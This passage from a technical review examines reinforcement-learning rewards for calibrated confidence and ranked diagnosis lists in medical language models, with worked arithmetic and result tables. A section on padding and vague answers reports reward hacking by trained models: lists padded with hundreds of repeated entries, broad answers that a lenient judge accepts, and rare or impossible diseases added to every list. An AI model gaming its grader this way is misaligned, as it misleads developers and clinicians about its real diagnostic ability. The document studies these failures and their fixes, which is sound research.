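Before division, the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so training makes the exaggerated response rarer. Rewards vary more within the group when the patient doesn't have appendicitis, so the division enlarges the loss less than the gain, making them the same size. Now only whether a response wins or loses matters. The exaggerated response beats the others for 60 percent of patients and loses for 40 percent, so training makes it more common. Once most responses say 90 percent, the same arithmetic favors 99 percent over 90. If a condition's probability is below one half, training pushes the estimate toward zero.

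Bereket and Leskovec observed this in two experiments. In the first, a minimal model estimated the success rates of 20 categories of invented yes-or-no questions. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter language model estimated the probability that disrupting one gene would strongly affect a measured trait of the cell.

| Training algorithm | ECE, invented data | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
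| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| PPO (an older algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation) | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all three, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Doctors face this kind of uncertainty when patients with identical records turn out to have different diseases. RLCR could have a similar problem when all the sampled answers agree, because they are then all right or all wrong, and the same comparison of confidences follows.

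The division also weakens penalties for wrong answers. If six of eight responses are wrong and two say "I don't know", the wrong answers get an advantage of −0.58 and the abstentions +1.73, whether λ is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that when a model rarely answers, GRPO behaves as if λ were 1, whatever its real value. A developer who sets λ to 4.5 to require 82 percent confidence would then be training the model to answer whenever its confidence is at least 50 percent. The value of λ does have some effect in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which may explain why the MedMCQA models still responded to *r*.

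The same flaw may explain an earlier failure. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tried to train one model to follow any confidence threshold the user put in the prompt, but its error rate hardly changed with the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure and found that most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds to keep large penalties from destabilizing training.

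Their 4-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19 percent of questions when the user required 10 percent confidence and on 49 percent when the user required 90 percent. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, short of the 90 percent requested. A user could therefore adjust one model for different risks, though not precisely. Mohamadi and colleagues, whose logic-puzzle models responded strongly to λ, used a variant of GRPO without the division.

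### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that using a single reward for both accuracy and calibration has a deeper problem. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88 to more than 98 percent, and it became more overconfident. Most other before-and-after studies found a smaller rise in confidence.

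The argument is that training for accuracy works against calibration in an overconfident model. Such training makes correct responses more common, and correct responses tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so average confidence rises when it needs to fall.

The proof compares the model's confidence with its accuracy but treats accuracy as fixed when calculating how to improve calibration. But if one percentage point of responses changes from wrong to correct, accuracy rises by a full point. Average confidence rises by one point multiplied by the difference between the typical confidence of correct and wrong responses, which can't exceed 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrows or stays the same. Accuracy and calibration may still interfere in practice, as Lee and Lee's results suggest, but this proof doesn't show that they must.

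Ma and colleagues propose a remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), that doesn't depend on the proof. It rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward changes only its own part of the response. The confidence reward is highest when the stated confidence matches a target that combines whether this particular answer was right with the share of the group's answers that were right. If six of eight answers match the key, that share is 75 percent, which is a steadier guide than scoring one answer as 1 or 0.

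On five mathematics tests, Qwen3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.435 before training and 0.128 after DCPO. Accuracy matched ordinary GRPO and was 4.3 percent higher than with RLCR. DCPO scores stated confidence by its absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance, and Tan and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper score. If the target were only 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model would score best by stating 0 or 100 percent confidence. Including the group average in the target reduces this incentive, but the scoring rule no longer guarantees honest confidence.

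### Confidence stuck at a few values

Even a proper score can't reinforce a confidence value that the model never produces. Wang and colleagues found that models rarely state a confidence below 50 percent. If a model does so in one response out of 100, more than 90 percent of training groups of eight responses will contain no such value. When they trained Qwen3 with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model lowered its typical confidence without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. From an easier to a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1 percent but its average confidence by only 9.7 percent.

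Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and assign each response a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 40 percent of the time, a correct answer receives 70 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. The added stage improved ECE and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed about the same.

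Lee and Lee extend the RLCR reward to also score the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. When an answer is wrong, the model loses points for stating confidence in the reasoning that led to it. On questions unlike the training data, this reduced Qwen3's ECE from 0.22 with RLCR to 0.17, with slightly higher accuracy.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, blame writing confidence as text. In their tests on mathematics and programming, models trained with RLCR and DCPO still gave only a handful of different confidence values, often the same one for correct and wrong answers. Their method reserves two special words, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes the probability of the first relative to the second as the model's confidence. This number can be anything between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, even if the model never samples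 a better one. In the medical test by Bentegeac and colleagues, a probability was also more informative than a stated rating.

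## Rewarding ranked lists of diagnoses

In Haven and Roe's teaching case, the doctor listed seven conditions, then chose tests to tell them apart. A confidence score on a single diagnosis doesn't help with choosing tests, because it leaves out the alternatives. Taveekitworachai and colleagues propose that the model output the differential diagnosis as a ranked list. They argue that a list matches how clinicians work and that a single answer can mislead a reader who trusts it too readily. Experiments with doctors are needed to learn how they actually use such lists.

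Existing exam questions can still be used to calculate the reward, because a program or a second model can check whether and where the diagnosis in the answer key appears on the list. The difficulty is deciding how the list's length should affect the reward.

### What a longer list earns

The hit reward is 1 if the keyed diagnosis appears anywhere in the list and 0 otherwise. The reciprocal-rank reward is 1 divided by the position of the keyed diagnosis, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and third place 0.33. It comes from research on search engines. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use a rank-sensitive reward. If the keyed diagnosis is in position *i* of a list of *n*, the model earns

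exp(−*i*/τ) / [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−*n*/τ)]

A list that omits the correct diagnosis earns 0. The number τ (tau) sets how steeply the reward falls from one position to the next. With τ = 0.8, the positions in a list of three are worth 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. The values add up to 1 for a list of any length, so each added diagnosis lowers the value of the positions above it.

Suppose a patient's findings fit four conditions, with chances of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of being the diagnosis in the answer key. The table shows the average reward for listing the one, two, three or four most likely conditions in order.

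| Diagnoses listed | Hit reward | Reciprocal-rank reward | Rank-sensitive, τ = 0.8 | Rank-sensitive, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Adding a condition with probability *p* in position *n* raises the average hit reward by *p* and the average reciprocal-rank reward by *p*/*n*. Neither amount can be negative, so adding another diagnosis never lowers the average reward, however unlikely the diagnosis is.

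The rank-sensitive reward has the opposite problem. Because the position weights add up to 1, the average reward is a weighted average of the listed conditions' probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The best list therefore contains only the most likely diagnosis, which is also the best answer under the single-key reward. Hua and colleagues prove that a shorter list earns more than a longer one if both have the correct diagnosis in the same position. Their proof doesn't consider cases in which the longer list includes a correct diagnosis that the shorter one misses. The weighted average accounts for those cases, and extra entries still don't raise it above the average reward for listing only the most likely diagnosis.

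A smaller τ reduces the penalty for listing more conditions, but a longer list still doesn't earn more than a short one. Listing all four conditions instead of one lowers the reward by 0.07 at τ = 0.8 and by 0.13 at τ = 1.5. Hua and colleagues use 0.8 while the model has little information and 1.5 once test results are in, so that it considers many conditions first and commits later. As τ approaches zero, only first place earns any reward, so the reward becomes a measure of top-1 accuracy, although Hua and colleagues describe this limit as the hit reward.

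### Why the lists stayed long

Hua and colleagues built their system for pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope and often need special stains to settle a diagnosis. The model reads the patient's history and the microscopic findings, then writes a ranked list of possible diagnoses and the tests that would narrow the list. After receiving the test results, it gives a final diagnosis.

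A simulator supplies the test results, reusing those in the original case report where it can. For other tests, it searches a database that links 1,629 diseases to 465 antibody stains, and a language model given the true diagnosis writes the results. The researchers used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 959 Chinese cases. A larger model judged each list. Besides the rank-sensitive reward, Qwen2.5 received 0.1 if the tests it requested could distinguish the listed diagnoses. It lost 0.3 for certain kinds of cheating, and any formatting error replaced the whole reward with a penalty.

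The prompt allows at most ten diagnoses and sets no minimum, and the format rules don't exclude a list of one. The bonus for useful tests may discourage this, since a test can't distinguish between diagnoses when there is only one. If a list of one doesn't earn the bonus, the best choice in the example above is a list of two, which earns 0.56. Even that is far shorter than the lists the trained models wrote.

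| Reward for the diagnosis | Average list length | Correct diagnosis in first list (%) | Final diagnosis correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit reward | 9.56 | 62.4 | 31.4 |
| Rank-sensitive, τ = 0.8 throughout | 8.66 | 65.2 | 32.5 |
| Rank-sensitive, τ = 1.5 throughout | 7.25 | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Rank-sensitive, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 7.39 | 64.8 | 38.2 |

The list lengths differed in the direction the arithmetic predicts. The hit reward produced lists close to the limit of ten, and the higher τ produced the shortest ones. But no version produced lists close to a single diagnosis, probably because training can reinforce only the lists a model writes. The prompt tells the model to continue until its list has a "high probability of including the final diagnosis", and the researchers sampled only four responses per case, so the model may rarely have written a list of one. If so, the breadth came from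 the prompt, and longer training with the same reward might remove it.

Changing τ between the two stages raised final accuracy by about six points. In the first list, the gain over the hit reward was only 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error for 386 test cases.

The next table compares the trained model with others. Supervised training used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model.

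| Model | Correct diagnosis in first list (%) | Final diagnosis correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 38.2 |
| 7B, supervised training | 49.6 | 30.1 |
| 32B, supervised training | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 62.4 | 45.0 |

The small model matched much larger ones at including the correct diagnosis in its list, but it was about ten points worse than the two 32-billion-parameter models at choosing it once results arrived. A list of seven is more likely to include the correct diagnosis than a list of three, so the first column fairly compares only models that write lists of similar length. A human expert who graded 50 of the cases gave the small model 68 percent for the list and 34 percent for the final diagnosis. The small model's accuracy on MedQA barely changed, from 53.5 to 52.5 percent.

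The simulator may also make the second stage too easy. In one example, a 96-year-old woman had a tumor on her eyelid. The model listed ten conditions but not the correct one, Kaposi sarcoma. It requested "PCR" (a test for genetic material) without saying what to look for. The simulator reported a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model then named the disease. A real laboratory would have had to ask which virus to test for.

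### Teaching an exam-trained model to write lists

In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested rewards for ranked lists of answers on exam questions. They started with the 19,778 multiple-choice questions used to train AlphaMed and had a language model rewrite them without the options. The model classified 14,382 as still having a clear answer. The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, rewarding one for matching the multiple-choice key and others for lists.

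The table gives averages over four collections of exam questions. A language model judged whether an entry in a list matched the answer key in meaning. The AlphaMed version shown is built on the same Qwen2.5 model.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Keyed answer in list (%) | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before training | 13.4 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Trained on multiple-choice key | 39.3 | 40.1 | 2.3 |
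| AlphaMed | 40.5 | 19.3 | 2.6 |
| Trained on lists, hit reward | 22.4 | 56.6 | 5.9 |
| Trained on lists, reciprocal rank | 18.2 | 61.6 | 17.0 |
| Trained on lists, reciprocal rank with a model as judge | 20.5 | 60.9 | 4.5 |

List training raised the share of lists containing the keyed answer from 40 percent to between 57 and 62 percent. The first two list rewards compare text, so a correct diagnosis worded differently from the key earns nothing. The reward in the last row instead uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check for a match. The model trained with it listed the keyed answer almost as often as the one trained with the plain reciprocal-rank reward, usually ranked it higher, and gave about a quarter as many entries.

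Models don't always need special training to produce good lists. When asked for a list, Gemini 2.5 Pro included the keyed answer 68 percent of the time, with an average of 3.4 entries. When asked for one short answer to the same questions, it was right 49 percent of the time. So it could often produce the keyed answer even when it gave a different one as its single answer. Without list training, Qwen2.5 was slightly less accurate with a list than with one answer, which suggests that list training helps small models more.

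The list-trained models scored only 18 to 22 percent on multiple-choice questions, against 39 percent for the model trained on the answer key. The untrained model scored 13 percent, but that is a poor baseline because it scored 31 percent when told to reason first. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 19 percent on MedMCQA, where guessing among the four options would average 25 percent. The scoring of that test was probably faulty, which would lower every multiple-choice average and could affect the list results too.

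The loss is avoidable, though. A model trained on a mixture of multiple-choice questions and lists with the hit reward scored 39.7 percent on multiple choice and included the keyed answer in 61.5 percent of its lists. This mixture lost almost nothing on either task, although Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that mixing formats isn't particularly effective because no mixture was best at everything. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge during training also helped. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 20 to 33 percent, and list accuracy fell by less than two points.

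### Two models trained on the same key

Critics of rewarding a single keyed answer expect it to suppress the alternatives. Results from the two models trained on multiple-choice keys conflict. The model that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained listed the keyed answer about as often after training (40.1 percent of the time) as before (40.0 percent). AlphaMed, trained from the same starting model on the same questions, listed it only 19.3 percent of the time. When asked for one short answer without options, the first model was right 46 percent of the time and AlphaMed 9 percent.

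The researchers point to two differences in training as possible explanations. AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps, and the researchers' model also earned a reward for correct formatting. In small-scale tests, their model's list accuracy was 37.9 percent without the formatting reward and 35.5 percent with twice as much training. Each change lowered accuracy slightly, but neither brought it close to AlphaMed's result.

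AlphaMed's deficit comes partly from replies with no list. Its lists averaged 2.59 entries when the researchers excluded empty replies and 1.93 when they counted them as zero, so about a quarter of its replies contained no usable list. Even among its usable lists, only about 26 percent included the keyed answer.

AlphaMed recovered after more training on lists with the hit reward. Its lists then included the keyed answer 57 percent of the time, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 40.5 to 38.4 percent. More training on multiple-choice keys instead reduced its list accuracy to 3.6 percent. AlphaMed probably still had the knowledge but had become worse at using it outside the exam's format.

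Training on keyed answers can therefore damage a model's ability to list alternatives, though it doesn't always, and a developer who checks only exam accuracy wouldn't notice the damage. The two models differed by about one point on multiple-choice questions but by 21 points on lists. The test looked only for the keyed answer, so neither figure measures whether the other entries in a list were sensible.

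### Padding and vague answers

Some models wrote very long lists under rewards that never penalize an extra entry. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues applied the hit reward to four other models, the models wrote lists averaging 772 to 831 entries. Three of the four also averaged more than 700 entries under the reciprocal-rank reward. Repeating an entry does not change either reward, and the researchers suggest that the models repeated entries and became less likely to stop.

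These lists can look good by the usual measure. One of the four models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, included the keyed answer 72 percent of the time with lists of about 800 entries, slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with three or four. When the keyed answer appeared, its average position was almost ninth. AlphaMed, which had already trained on multiple-choice keys, kept its lists to about five entries. The researchers think that early training on a simple format may have made the later training more stable.

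They also tried a penalty for length, which multiplies the reward by

1 − λ × (number of entries − 1)

and never goes below zero. With λ = 0.3, a list of two keeps 70 percent of its reward, a list of four keeps 10 percent, and a list of five earns nothing. In the example with four conditions, the average hit reward becomes 0.50 for one entry, 0.56 for two and 0.38 for three. A second diagnosis is worth adding only if its chance is more than 43 percent of the first one's, whatever the danger of leaving it out.

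In practice, the penalty nearly eliminated the lists. AlphaMed had written short lists and three other models had written long ones, but after training with λ = 0.3, all four averaged 1.2 to 1.4 entries. The share of their lists containing the keyed answer fell from 57–66 percent to 27–34 percent. A milder penalty of λ = 0.1, applied to the reciprocal-rank reward, still reduced the lists of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 1.5 entries. The model then included the keyed answer 36 percent of the time, less often than before any training. Exam questions usually have one strong candidate, so even a small penalty on length makes a single answer the best choice for most of them.

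A model can also cover many diagnoses with a few vague entries. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave the judge shorter instructions, the model learned to write broad or grouped answers that the judge accepted. Under the full instructions, which rule out entries such as "infection" or several answers joined by "or", its list accuracy was 32 percent instead of 61 percent. They also trained a model to give one short answer and checked only whether the phrase from the answer key appeared in it, and the model began to give several answers instead of one.

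Hua and colleagues found two similar kinds of reward hacking. Their models added rare diseases to every list in case one matched, which sometimes produced impossible diagnoses, such as a disease that only affects the opposite sex. The models also listed broad categories that the judge could match with many diseases.

To deal with impossible diagnoses, the researchers had the judge look for entries that plainly contradict the true diagnosis or name a disease that doesn't exist. One such entry cancels the reward for the whole list and triggers the 0.3 penalty. A rare disease that is merely unlikely isn't penalized, except that the other positions are worth less.

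To catch vague answers, they gave the judge the differential diagnosis from the original case report. Its entries resemble the true diagnosis but are wrong, so a candidate that matches most of them is too broad to be useful. If the true diagnosis is appendicitis and the report also listed an ovarian cyst and an ectopic pregnancy, "abdominal disease" matches all three and fails the check. The check needs a recorded differential, which only 384 of the 959 training cases had.

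Some of the trained model's lists were still poor. Eight of the ten entries for the woman with the eyelid tumor began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor", "metastatic epithelial tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign. For a man with liver cancer that had spread to his mouth, four of the nine entries just added "metastatic" to conditions already on the list. The correct diagnosis was first, but the repeated entries added no serious alternative.

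### A list of fixed length

Fixing the list's length in advance removes the incentive to add or drop entries. *SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for photographs of skin conditions. Its model outputs a set number of ranked diagnoses and receives more reward the higher the first correct one appears. If the list must have six entries, the best strategy is to name the six most likely conditions in order of probability.

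The team tested the model on 1,000 images from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection. The model's first answer was correct 29 percent of the time, and one of its first six was correct 71 percent of the time, compared with 18 and 43 percent for GPT-5.2. On about 200 images that dermatologists had checked, GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the first answer (39 against 37 percent), but the smaller model did better on the first six (79 against 69 percent).

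Most of this advantage came from two steps other than the list reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues changed how the model processes images and first trained it to describe what it saw. Without these steps, the model named the right condition first for 15 percent of the public images and among its first six answers for 45 percent. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 10 and 31 percent. List training therefore seems to have added about 5 percentage points to the first answer and 14 to the first six, which fits a reward for including the right condition and ranking it well.

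The judge grading these tests accepted a more specific form of the correct disease, or a broader category if it led to much the same treatment. It rejected labels as broad as "dermatitis" or "skin cancer", and any answer that confused a benign condition with a malignant one.

The drawback is that every patient gets the same number of diagnoses, so the length of the list doesn't reflect how uncertain the case is. The student in the University of Maryland quiz, who had classic signs of appendicitis, would get as many diagnoses as a patient whose symptoms could have many causes.

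### Lists checked against one accepted answer

All of these list rewards still depend on an answer key with one diagnosis per case. Taveekitworachai and colleagues checked 1,149 lists against expert labels and found 43 that lacked the key's diagnosis but contained another that the experts accepted. A reward based on the key would give those lists no credit.

In the same comparison, 233 lists contained the keyed answer in nearly identical wording. For 78 of those questions, the experts accepted only one answer, so those lists were complete. For the other 155, the experts accepted several answers, and the model listed all of them 55 times, or 35 percent. This figure is probably too low because the word matching was strict. Still, a reward that requires only one keyed answer does not train a model to find the others.

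*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) describes a way to reward several correct answers without asking for a list. The task is to predict the diagnoses a patient will receive at the next visit, usually more than one. The model writes a group of responses with one diagnosis each, and responses that name the same correct diagnosis share a single point. If five of eight responses name one correct diagnosis, a sixth names another and two are wrong, the five earn 0.2 each, the sixth earns 1 and the wrong ones earn 0. GRPO then gives the sixth response an advantage of +2.54 and each of the five −0.17. Under a plain reward for correctness, all six would get +0.58.

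This reward can't teach the model a correct diagnosis that none of its responses named, so the researchers add supervised training on the full set of recorded diagnoses.

Splitting the point among responses that give the same correct diagnosis could also preserve alternatives when only one diagnosis is correct and nobody knows which. Of the imagined patients, 50 percent have appendicitis, 30 percent a ruptured cyst and 20 percent an ectopic pregnancy. If seven responses give appendicitis and one gives cyst, the seven split the point when appendicitis is correct, while the cyst response gets a full point when cyst is correct. On average, the cyst response scores 0.20 above the group mean, so training on the raw scores would make it more common. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the cyst response's rare large gain the same size as its more frequent small loss, and its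 average advantage becomes −0.53. A developer who wanted this benefit would have to remove the division, as Bereket and Leskovec did for stated probabilities.

A ranked list does not show how much more likely one diagnosis is than the next, and neither does a varied group of responses. Taveekitworachai and colleagues acknowledge that the first diagnosis on a list may have a 50 percent chance of being correct while the rest are far less likely. They suggest combining lists with methods that train a model to state its confidence.

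## Rewarding sets of acceptable answers

Puri and colleagues, from the MIT group behind RLCR, developed Multi-Answer RL, which trains a model to give several answers in one response and state its confidence in each.

The method covers questions with several acceptable answers, such as a programming task that many different programs would solve. It also covers questions with one right answer but too little information to identify it, as with the woman in Haven and Roe's teaching case before her pregnancy test. A model can be 90 percent confident in each of several acceptable answers, but if only one answer can be right, its confidences shouldn't add up to more than 100 percent.

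### One point per accepted answer

The prompt asks for exactly K different answers, where the developer chooses K in advance. The model earns one point for each answer on the accepted list, and nothing at all if it repeats an answer. The version with confidence scores then subtracts the average Brier score of the K answers:

reward = number of accepted answers − average of (*q* − *c*)²

Here *q* is the confidence stated for an answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is on the accepted list and 0 otherwise. The table shows what earns the highest reward before the confidence penalty.

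| Answers given (K) | Answers on the accepted list | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Match the key, as in ordinary RLVR |
| 3 | 1 | Include the keyed answer within three tries |
| 3 | 5 | Name any three of the accepted answers |
| 3 | 2 | Name both accepted answers and fill the third place with anything |

With one answer and a one-entry key, the version with confidence scores is the same as RLCR.

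Of the imagined patients, 50 percent have appendicitis, 30 percent a ruptured cyst and 20 percent an ectopic pregnancy. With K = 3, a model that names all three conditions always earns the full point. The penalty for confidences of 50, 30 and 20 percent averages 0.21, which leaves a score of 0.79. Confidences of 98, 1 and 1 percent would leave 0.68, so the model does best by reporting the true proportions.

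Averaging the penalty over K answers also makes honest attempts safer. When K is 3, an answer with a 10 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.07, compared with 0.01 under RLCR, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing in either case. However, the penalty for overstating confidence in any one answer is only a third as large.

### Synthetic patients with a computed differential

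For their medical test, Puri and colleagues needed patients with a recorded differential diagnosis. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, had created about 1.3 million synthetic patients with coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. For each patient, a program picked one of 49 diseases and drew symptoms and medical history from a knowledge base that summarizes more than 20,000 medical papers. A telemedicine company's rule-based system then used the symptoms to produce a ranked list of possible diseases with a probability for each.

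The researchers discarded patients whose actual disease was missing from the differential. They also raised the rates of very rare diseases, so disease frequencies differ from those in a clinic. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark built from the same records, stresses that the differential lists alternative explanations, not diseases the patient has at the same time. Multi-Answer RL gives a point for any disease on the list, whether or not the patient has it.

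Puri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 25,000 of these patients with K = 3 and required exact wording. The table leaves out confidence scores.

| Model and prompt | Coverage | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three answers | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1,131 |
| Trained on single answers, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Trained on single answers, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
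| Trained on sets, asked for three | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

The meaning of "coverage" is unclear. The formula calculates the share of the model's three answers that are on the accepted list, but the researchers label the column as the average number of correct answers per set. A score of 0.79 would be high as a share but low as a count out of three. The programming scores must be counts because they exceed 1, but in a test with K between 2 and 5, scores fell from 0.78 to 0.62, as a share would. The order of the four rows is the same under either reading, but neither gives the fraction of a patient's differential diagnosis that the model recovered.

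The results weaken the claim that training on single answers destroys knowledge of the alternatives. The single-answer model scored 0.67 when simply prompted for a set, more than twice the untrained model's 0.31. Some of this gain probably comes from learning the dataset's exact disease names. The training may also have been more lenient than grading against an exam key, because the reward formula with K = 1 accepts any disease on the differential.

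But repeatedly sampling the single-answer model produced fewer alternatives than sampling the set-trained model. Thirty answers from the single-answer model contained about four distinct diagnoses on average, while ten sets of three from the set-trained model contained about eight. Set training also raised coverage from 0.67 to 0.79.

Top-1 accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42 with set training. The single-answer model lost just as much when it was asked for three answers, so the loss seems to come from the three-answer format and not from set training. Puri and colleagues didn't report whether the set-trained model could regain the lost accuracy when asked for one answer. In programming, the first answer was right more often after set training (49 percent) than after single-answer training (29 percent).

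Asking a model for a set of answers didn't always recover the alternatives. A model trained with RLCR to give one answer and a confidence had a coverage of 0.65 over three samples. When it was asked for a set, its coverage was 0.49 and its top-1 accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.32. A model trained to give sets with confidence scores had a coverage of 0.77 and a top-1 accuracy of 0.43.

One case shows a weakness of the accepted lists. A 61-year-old man had stabbing chest pain, breathlessness and fever, and was coughing up blood. The single-answer model diagnosed tuberculosis with 95 percent confidence. The set-trained model gave pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) 45 percent, pneumonia 35 percent and tuberculosis 20 percent. The accepted list had nine entries, including acid reflux and two kinds of angina, but not pulmonary embolism. The set-trained model's leading diagnosis therefore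 counted as an error, although a doctor would normally want to rule it out in such a patient.

### Calibration of a whole set

A set is well calibrated if its combined confidence matches how often it contains at least one accepted answer. When only one answer can be right, the combined confidence is the sum of the individual ones. When several answers can be accepted, Puri and colleagues calculate it as

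1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃)

For the man with the bloody cough, this is 1 − 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80, or 71 percent. The formula treats the answers as independent, which is doubtful for diagnoses that share symptoms.

The next table gives the ECE in percentage points. The trivia questions lack one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| What the confidence describes | DDXPlus | Trivia | Programming |
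|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set, trained without confidence scores | 13 | 47 | 44 |
| Whole set, trained with confidence scores | 2 | 44 | 26 |
| First answer in the set, trained with confidence scores | 1 | 31 | 37 |
| Single answer, trained with RLCR | 2 | 13 | 53 |

Scoring the confidences made the sets on DDXPlus almost perfectly calibrated on average, but it hardly helped on trivia. The gains in coverage were also smaller on trivia, where three samples from the single-answer model scored 0.17, the same model asked for a set scored 0.23, and the set-trained model scored 0.27. Top-1 accuracy was 0.19 for both the single-answer and set-trained models.

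The model was poorly calibrated on trivia because it tended to make its three confidences add up to 100 percent, although its sets contained the right answer only about 27 percent of the time. An accurate total would usually have been far below 100 percent and would have earned more reward, but the model didn't try such totals often enough during training to learn this.

### A probability for every candidate

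In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models list every answer they considered possible and assign probabilities that added up to 1. On open-ended questions, the list also included "None of the above", so that a model could assign some probability to the correct answer not being among those it had listed. The model's answer was the candidate with the highest probability.

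They compared this with asking for one answer and one confidence. Two of the three multiple-choice tests were medical, and the open-ended questions mixed trivia and clinical cases. The table shows ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Multiple choice, one confidence | Multiple choice, all candidates | Open-ended, one confidence | Open-ended, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 26 | 14 | 28 | 10 |
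| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 43 | 20 | 63 | 33 |
| Qwen3 4B, after reinforcement learning | 32 | 18 | 25 | 9 |

Accuracy changed by about two points at most. On multiple-choice questions, asking Qwen3 for a full distribution reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) more than reinforcement learning with a single confidence score did. Removing the "None of the above" option affected the small model most, raising its ECE on open-ended questions from 33 to 50.

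The reinforcement learning used the RLCR reward for the final answer and gave −1 to any response whose probabilities didn't add up to 1, so it trained the other probabilities only indirectly. A model could split the remaining 50 percent between a cyst and an ectopic pregnancy in any proportion without changing its reward, whereas Multi-Answer RL scores each confidence.

Listing candidate answers suits diagnosis better than mathematics, where a chain of steps normally leads to one result. On competition problems, asking Qwen3 for a distribution of answers lowered its accuracy from 73 to 67 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74 percent.

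### Choosing how many answers to give

A fixed K has the same drawback as the fixed-length lists for skin conditions, because a clear case gets as many answers as a doubtful one. If the model chooses how many answers to give, the reward has to balance precision (the share of the model's answers that are acceptable) and recall (the share of the acceptable answers that the model gave).

Suppose a condition has three acceptable treatments. A model that names two of them and nothing else has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 67 percent. A model that names all three along with three unsuitable ones has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent. The F1 score combines the two measures:

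F1 = 2 × acceptable answers given / (answers given + answers on the accepted list)

The shorter response scores 0.80 and the longer one 0.67.

In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) used this score to train models that answer general-knowledge questions by searching Wikipedia. About 19 percent of their 50,000 training questions had more than one accepted answer. A response with at least one accepted answer earns 1 − α(1 − F1), and a correctly formatted response with none earns 0.1. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much missing or extra answers reduce the reward.

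Applied to the imagined patients, each of whom has one correct diagnosis, the formula gives these average rewards.

| Diagnoses listed | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Appendicitis, cyst | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Appendicitis, cyst, ectopic pregnancy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The same three and one that is never correct | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

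At α = 0.8, the best list leaves out ectopic pregnancy, the most dangerous of the three. At the lower values of α, it includes all three and still excludes the useless fourth.

Changing α affected the trained models in the same direction. The 7-billion-parameter model settled at almost one answer per question when α was 0.8, while the number of answers grew rapidly when α was 0.2. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4, which produced an average of 1.5 answers per question. At that setting, the model gave a single answer to 75 percent of the questions and averaged 2.3 answers on the most ambiguous test.

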